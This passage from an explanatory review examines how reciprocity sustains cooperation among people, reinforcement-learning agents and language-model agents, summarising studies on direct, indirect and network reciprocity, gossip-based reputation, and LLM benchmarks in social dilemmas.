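|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 75% |

Equal shares also count as help in both directions, which raises the figures further. An average order had between seven and eight shared items, although a given pair would usually have shared only some of them. The 60 per cent may therefore be no higher than two people with different tastes would produce by chance.

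The study acknowledges that coordination between different preferences can look like reciprocity, so it includes a stricter test. This counts only cases in which a member bought an item only once and took a smaller share than someone who bought it repeatedly. Such a purchase is more likely to be a favour, although the member may have tried the item and disliked it. On average, members returned 46 per cent of this kind of help, compared with 88 per cent of all help.

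The balance between the mechanisms also depends on how one defines help. For 13 clubs, the study could instead treat whoever joined a purchase later as the helper. The results then changed considerably:

| | Smaller share counts as help | Joining later counts as help |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, within the same order | 60% | 19% |
| Direct, across orders | much less common | 33% |
| Indirect, within and across orders | least common | 35% |
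| Help returned on average | 88% | 63% |

Direct reciprocity remained more common than indirect under both definitions, but the comparison is biased towards direct reciprocity because any favour that could count as either counts as direct. The finding that clubs rely on both is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much each contributes.

It is also unclear how much reciprocity helps the clubs. Average reciprocity ranged from about 60 to 92 per cent across clubs, and the sample included some that had closed, but the study did not test whether more reciprocal clubs lasted longer.

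### Does responding to others pay?

People differ most from the models in their willingness to pass help on, which is called upstream reciprocity. *Upstream reciprocity in heterogeneous networks* (2009) notes that several experiments have found it in people, although in theory it needs another mechanism to support it. Participants in the study by Melamed and colleagues passed help on even when no other form of reciprocity was present.

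People passed on too little help to make giving worthwhile for the person who starts the chain. If Alice gives Bob one extra point, he passes on 0.13 points, the next person passes on 13 per cent of that, and so on, for a total of about 0.15 points. Each point given is worth two to its recipient, so even if the whole total came back to Alice, she would recover only 0.3 points of the one she gave. Passing help on may still benefit the group, because recipients gain more than givers lose.

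Reputation can make up for Alice's gift if enough people know about it. Each later partner who hears of it gives her about 0.18 points more, or 0.36 after doubling, so she needs three such partners to recover her point. They must also be people she has not recently given to, because people who had received a gift from their partner ignored how that partner treated others. In a small group where everyone has dealt with everyone else, a good reputation may therefore earn Alice little beyond what her direct relationships already provide.

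## Do learning algorithms and language-model agents cooperate this way?

In most of the models so far, agents imitate others who earn more. A reinforcement-learning agent instead learns from its own rewards, without comparing them with its neighbours'. It tries different actions, estimates what each one earns in the long run, and increasingly chooses the actions with the highest estimates.

This difference can reverse an outcome. Under generalized reciprocity, a lone defector can earn more than the reciprocators around it but less than it would by cooperating. Imitators therefore copy it, while a defector that learns from its own rewards has a reason to start cooperating. To learn this, however, it would have to keep cooperating long enough for its help to pass through the population and return to it.

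Learning from rewards also removes the main advantage of clusters. When agents imitate, a cooperator's strategy can spread to its neighbours, who then help each other. A learner that starts to cooperate changes only its own behaviour. Suppose a learner has two neighbours on a ring, with b = 3 and c = 1. Under death-birth updating, selection favours cooperators on this ring because b/c exceeds the number of neighbours. But helping both neighbours lowers the learner's payoff by 2 per round, since the help it receives doesn't change. It will learn to defect unless its neighbours respond to what it does.

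### What Q-learners discover

Many studies of learning agents use Q-learning. A Q-learning agent stores a number for each action in each situation it can recognise. It usually takes the action with the highest number but occasionally picks one at random. It then moves that action's number towards the reward it received plus a discount factor, between 0 and 1, times the value it expects from the next situation. The discount factor sets how much later rewards count, so it has much the same role as the continuation probability δ.

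*Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, published in September 2026, determines when Q-learners can sustain cooperation through direct, indirect and network reciprocity, among other mechanisms. It tests the three kinds of reciprocity separately, and no agent combines two of them.

Under direct reciprocity, each agent remembers what both players did in the last round. Two such learners cannot settle on tit-for-tat. Against a tit-for-tat player, an agent earns most by always cooperating if its discount factor is above c/b, and by always defecting if it is below. Either way, it stops copying its partner. Simulated agents that started as permanent defectors learned win-stay, lose-shift instead. Suppose both players use this strategy, with b = 3 and c = 1. A player that defects once earns 3, but both then defect in the next round and earn nothing before cooperation resumes. Cooperating would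 have earned the player 2 in each of those rounds, so it is better if the discount factor exceeds 1/2, or c/(b − c) in general.

Tit-for-tat reappeared when agents learned which of 100 complete strategies to use, instead of which action to take. The agents moved from permanent defection to tit-for-tat, then to generous tit-for-tat, and finally cycled through several strategies while cooperation stayed close to 100 per cent. Learning over strategies is closer to evolution, because whole strategies compete on their long-run payoffs.

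For indirect reciprocity under scoring, discriminators are stable if the discount factor multiplied by q exceeds c/b, where q is the chance of knowing a partner's reputation. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.9, the discount factor must be above 0.37. But the agents in this test always refused bad recipients and learned only how to treat good ones. They could not learn to help bad recipients to protect their own score, and that incentive is the main weakness of scoring. The simulations of the leading eight norms are better evidence. In them, agents that began as defectors could learn each norm's cooperative strategy when reputations were reliable.

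Learning algorithms sometimes cooperate without reciprocating, so a high cooperation rate among them is not enough evidence that a mechanism works. In a one-shot donation game, two identical Q-learners with high initial expectations can keep returning to cooperation even though defection always pays more. Their estimate of defection's value slowly rises until both switch to it. Their payoffs then collapse, the estimate falls, and both switch back. With b = 2 and c = 1, this cycle can continue if they choose at random less than about 29 per cent of the time.

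### Neighbours for agents that do not copy

Q-learners on a network always learned to defect in an ordinary public goods game, as expected for agents that do not imitate. They cooperated only when *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* added an environment that defection could damage. In one version, the game multiplies each contribution by 2.8 when the environment is healthy and by 1.2 when it is degraded. The chance of damage equals the share of members who defect, and recovery requires everyone to contribute.

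In a group of four, an agent that keeps its unit gets 0.7 less from the shared pot, for a net gain of 0.3. But it also creates a one in four chance of damage that would reduce its payoff in the next round by 1.6. That is an expected loss of 0.4, so contributing is better. In a group of five, the gain is 0.44 and the expected loss only 0.32, so the agent learns to defect. This calculation depends on how many agents share each game, not on clusters or an agent's total number of neighbours.

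Belonging to fewer groups helped agents stop defecting sooner, but through an effect that the formula b/c > k doesn't include. Agents in fewer groups collect fewer samples between updates, so their estimates are noisier, and a lucky run of cooperative encounters can break their habit of defecting.

Fixed neighbours can also help learners by bringing the same partners back. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, studied this in 300 random networks of 32 agents. The agents learned to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma using neural networks instead of a table of values. The payoffs corresponded to a benefit five times the cost. In each interaction, an agent met a random neighbour and saw that neighbour's last action. That action may have been towards another agent, so it worked partly as a reputation.

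Sparse networks produced more cooperation. In one type of network, most populations ended in complete mutual defection once any two agents had more than a 20 per cent chance of being neighbours, or about six neighbours each. Son and colleagues explain this through the discount factor. Against a partner that retaliates, permanent cooperation is worth 20 and permanent defection −19.5 if the discount factor is 0.99. But an agent with many neighbours will probably meet a different partner next, who may use a different strategy, and this has much the same effect as lowering the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.2, which is the textbook threshold c/b, cooperation and defection are worth the same. On this explanation, sparse networks support cooperation because agents meet the same partners more often.

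Mutual defection also seemed to depend on path length, the number of steps between two agents along the shortest route. In networks where agents had four neighbours on average, less than 60 per cent of interactions ended in mutual defection if the average path was longer than 3.5 steps. With paths shorter than 3 steps, the figure could exceed 90 per cent. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster along short paths. However, they shortened the paths by redirecting links at random, which also breaks up closed triads, so the comparison does not show which change was responsible.

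These agents had both fixed neighbours and a record of past behaviour, but every run included the record, so the experiments don't show how much each contributed. A further set of experiments removed the network by letting agents choose partners from the whole population. Partner choice produced widespread cooperation when agents saw only their opponents' past actions. When they also saw who the opponent was, mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent of interactions if they saw one past action, but stayed above 50 per cent if they saw five or ten.

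Recognising a partner can hurt cooperation here, even though direct reciprocity depends on it. Son and colleagues attribute this to an unequal burden of learning. Nobody chooses a known defector, so a defector plays only with the partner it has selected and needs to learn how to exploit just one agent. A cooperator attracts many partners and must learn separately to retaliate against each exploiter. A longer record lets it respond to every defector in the same way. Theorists can assume that agents already know how to use what they remember, but learning agents have to work this out from limited experience.

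### Why praise needs partners who return

Reputation is especially hard to learn because its rewards arrive indirectly. If Ada helps Ben, Ben may praise her, Cleo may then help her, and Cleo's own reputation may rise as a result. Standard learning algorithms have to discover this chain from scattered rewards. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (May 2026), Lin, Poupart and colleagues propose calculating the effects of this chain instead. The agent observes how the others act and gossip, fits a model of each, and uses these models to work out how a small change in its own behaviour would affect its later rewards.

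In the main test, one learner faced a permanent defector and a conditional cooperator that became more generous as its own reputation and its partner's improved. The learner chose how much to help each and what to report after receiving help. When partners met repeatedly, it earned 99 per cent of the payoff that Lin and colleagues use as a reference for full cooperation. When each agent could help each of the others only once, it earned 79 per cent. Two other algorithms, one standard and one that scales rewards by the agent's reputation, learned almost never to cooperate, even when partners met repeatedly.

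The learner that met each partner only once still adjusted its help to the recipient's reputation, but it stopped adjusting its reports. Praising the conditional cooperator raises its reputation and makes it more generous. An agent that praises it benefits from that generosity if they meet again, but otherwise gets little back. Direct reciprocity therefore supports reputation here by giving agents a reason to provide useful information. Most models miss this effect because their observers judge accurately or make random errors, but never need an incentive to report.

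This experiment compares reputation alone with reputation and repetition together, but no run had repetition without reputation. Removing repeated partners also shortened the game, which left agents less time to benefit from a good reputation and may explain some of the 20-point difference. Lin and colleagues also kept the other agents' strategies fixed, so the experiment shows that a learner can fit into a population that already uses reputation, but not that a population of learners would start using it.

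### Learning how to judge others

In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ten agents learn both how to judge each other and how to act on their judgments. Each agent starts with a neutral opinion of everyone and shares its opinions with its neighbours on a communication network. One part of the algorithm combines the neighbours' opinions with the agent's own. Another revises the agent's opinion of a partner after they play, using their last two encounters. Agents play with random partners, so the network determines only who shares opinions with whom.

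This is the fullest combination among the studies of learning algorithms, and Song and colleagues also removed its parts separately. Without gossip, cooperation dropped markedly even though the agents still had their own experience, which supports the view that reputation adds something to direct reciprocity. Without the part that learns from experience, there was no cooperation at all. But first-hand encounters are the only source of evidence about anyone's behaviour, so without them the agents also had nothing to gossip about. The second result therefore does not show that retaliating against one's own partners is more important than reputation.

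Cooperation was highest on networks with a few well-connected hubs, lower on small-world networks, which combine local links with some shortcuts, and lowest when everyone could gossip with everyone. Hubs may have helped opinions spread and converge. Clusters of cooperators cannot explain the difference, because partners were chosen at random. Training also pulled each agent's opinions towards its neighbours' average, so the agents were not completely free to develop any norm or none.

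The norms the agents developed hardly resemble the leading eight. In a fully connected network, agents tended to defect against partners they had previously cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had defected against. Agents at the edge of a hub network cooperated in almost every situation, but less reliably after mutual cooperation. Neither pattern punishes defectors in an obvious way. The agents may have learned to take turns, or their behaviour may work only against others trained the same way.

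One trained agent also did well among agents with fixed rules. In one population, the agents helped only those with very good reputations and would have defected forever without the trained agent. It cooperated until its reputation was good enough for them to help it. Gossip then improved the others' reputations, and they began to help each other. In a mixed population, the trained agent only slightly reduced its help to unconditional cooperators, whom it could exploit, apparently because others would have heard if it had stopped.

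Gossip can also spread too widely. In Wu and Silva's model, agents judge what they see by fixed rules and average their opinions with those of nearby agents. Wu and Silva add each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, to its reward. In a prisoner's dilemma with 15 agents at randomly changing tables of five, agents with reputations cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds, while those without always defected.

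That contrast is weak evidence about indirect reciprocity, because the added reward gives an agent reason to cooperate even if nobody ever treats it differently because of its reputation. Defecting gains exactly 1 per round in this game, but turning a very bad reputation into a very good one is worth up to 2 per round through that reward. How far gossip spread made little difference, probably because each agent saw four others every round and soon knew most of the population first-hand.

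In a second game, ten agents moved around gathering apples, which stopped growing back wherever the agents had picked them all. Agents could temporarily remove each other from play. Those without reputations ended up collecting about 50 apples each, while those with reputations collected more than 110. Harvests were largest when agents shared opinions across the whole population, but they were also less equal. Wu and Silva suggest that everybody then punished agents with bad reputations, leaving them little chance to recover. Local gossip kept most of the benefit and avoided this problem. The model combines reputation with a changing communication network, but the added reward makes it impossible to tell how much reciprocity contributed.

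### Language models remember partners better than they use reputations

A language-model agent usually chooses its actions by reading the rules and history of the game as text, rather than by imitating other players or updating its strategy through trial and error during the game. Whether it cooperates depends on how it interprets that text, and the way an experimenter presents a reputation can matter as much as the incentives.

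The benchmark *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without reasoning. Stronger models have since appeared. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the repeated and reputation versions, each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, and models saw what had happened in up to three past rounds.

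The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection, in which models with higher payoffs became more common. They could not calculate these results for reputation.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
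| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partners' own rounds only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of those who delegate to it, and a contract lets players agree on payments that depend on their actions. The benchmark compared all of these arrangements but did not combine any. The margins of error are about 0.14 for repetition and for the simpler reputation system, and about 0.10 for the more detailed one, so the exact size of the gap between repetition and reputation is uncertain.

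The gap is still surprising, because Tewolde and colleagues show that repetition and reputation could both sustain full cooperation at these settings. Their models seem not to have used the records as reciprocators would. They cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no history, so a good record brought little benefit. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against agents that had just defected. Under reputation, the models often mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions when choosing actions, but they did not mention reciprocity.

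The models cooperated less when they also had information about a partner's earlier partners, although in theory agents need this information to recognise a justified refusal to cooperate. They may have had trouble with the longer histories, since they also tended to cooperate more when Tewolde and colleagues showed them fewer past rounds. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had the highest average payoff of any model under repetition, 0.65, but only 0.09 under the more detailed reputation system.

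The effect of selection again shows the contrast between learning and imitation. No model changed its behaviour, but models that did well with others became more common, and repetition then produced nearly full cooperation. A mixed group can therefore cooperate poorly for a time even if the mechanism would work well among the agents that survive selection.

### When gossip does work

In February 2026, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, reported much better results for reputation. They used a donation game in which no pair ever met twice, so the study tests reputation alone. After each decision, the recipient could send a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The agents aimed to maximise their own long-run payoff in a game without a known end. Zhu and colleagues report these cooperation rates:

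| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Stronger models than these have also appeared. The four models in the lower half, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, followed the incentives closely. They never cooperated without gossip, and even with gossip they mostly defected when the game had a known end. Some of the other models still cooperated when the end was known, although a self-interested agent gains nothing by doing so. The reasoning models also tended to criticise defectors, while the others mostly described defections neutrally.

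Gossip gave the agents some protection against exploitation. When a permanent defector joined, the agents helped it less and less as reports accumulated. When two intruders praised each other and spread false complaints, most models still earned more than the intruders, because agents could compare the gossip with their own experience and learn whose reports to trust. Their own experience therefore helped even without repeated partners.

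### Why the two reputation results differ

The most likely reason is that gossip includes a judgement of an action. The benchmark shows that a partner defected last round, but not how to interpret it. A message that criticises the partner also suggests how others will treat that partner. Zhu and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. Cooperation dropped sharply when agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. It partly recovered when they had one, but several models still did worse than with full messages. The classical theory assumes a shared social norm that supplies this meaning.

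Other differences probably contributed. The benchmark mixed different models, which may interpret the same record differently, while Zhu and colleagues report results for one model at a time. Copies of the same model are more likely to agree about who deserves help, an advantage that human strangers and agents from different companies would not have.

The games also differed. In the donation game, only one agent decides at a time, so a donor does not have to guess what its partner will do. In the benchmark, both players choose at once, and a cooperator may lose out to a defector in the same round, which fits the models' frequent mentions of uncertainty. The benchmark also included more complicated games, and several models defected in the first round of the public goods game, before anyone had a record.

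A longer future is a less convincing explanation. Zhu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, and their agents generally cooperated more when it was higher. But the benchmark's continuation probability of 0.8 is also well above the minimum for its prisoner's dilemma, where c/b is 1/2. Under reputation, its models tended to cooperate more when continuation was less likely, although this weakens the incentive to cooperate. Shared meaning has more direct support as an explanation than the others do, because only the test with digits changes the form of the information while keeping the game and the models the same.

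The benchmark's low score therefore shows that a bare list of past actions is a poor reputation system for a mixed group of the models tested, not that language models are incapable of indirect reciprocity. Neither study let agents both meet the same partners repeatedly and hear about them from others, so they do not show whether gossip would improve on repetition.

### Language models in a human experiment

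Language models face a different problem on networks, where an agent may have to treat all its neighbours alike. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (June 2026), Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues replaced the roughly 1,200 people in the earlier network experiment with language models. They kept the same payoffs and networks but called the two actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, an agent saw its neighbours' last choices and payoffs and chose one action towards all of them.

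The nine models were all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. They were Llama 3.1 in two sizes, an altered version of each, Llama 4, DeepSeek LLM in two sizes, SmolLM and Qwen3-32B. Newer open models are stronger. Cooperation varied widely among the nine, and Qwen3-32B cooperated most. Llama 4 came closest to the human results on the square grid, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used it for the rest of the analysis. Because they chose it for this match, its average on the grid is weak evidence that it behaves like people. Its results on the experiment's uneven network are a better test.

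| | People, average | People, spread | Llama 4, average | Llama 4, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points. As in the human groups, cooperation among the Llama 4 agents fell early and then levelled off, and it was similar on the two fixed networks. Cooperation was higher with fixed neighbours on the grid but lower with them on the uneven network. The study varied the network and whether neighbours stayed the same, but it did not include reputation or separate the effect of local contact from that of repeated dealings.

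Agents and people differed much more in their individual behaviour. In three of the four cases, the agents were far more alike than the people were. They also responded differently to their neighbours. On the fixed grid, the chance that an agent would cooperate again after cooperating differed from that of a person in the same situation by an average of 39 percentage points. After defecting on that grid, agents responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way from people.

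Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random brought some results closer to those of human groups. On the grid, it reduced the average difference from humans after cooperation from 39 to 25 points. But random choices add variety and don't make the other agents respond as people do. If the payoffs changed or the agents learned more about their neighbours, this mixed group could react quite differently from a human one, even though the two had cooperated at similar rates before.
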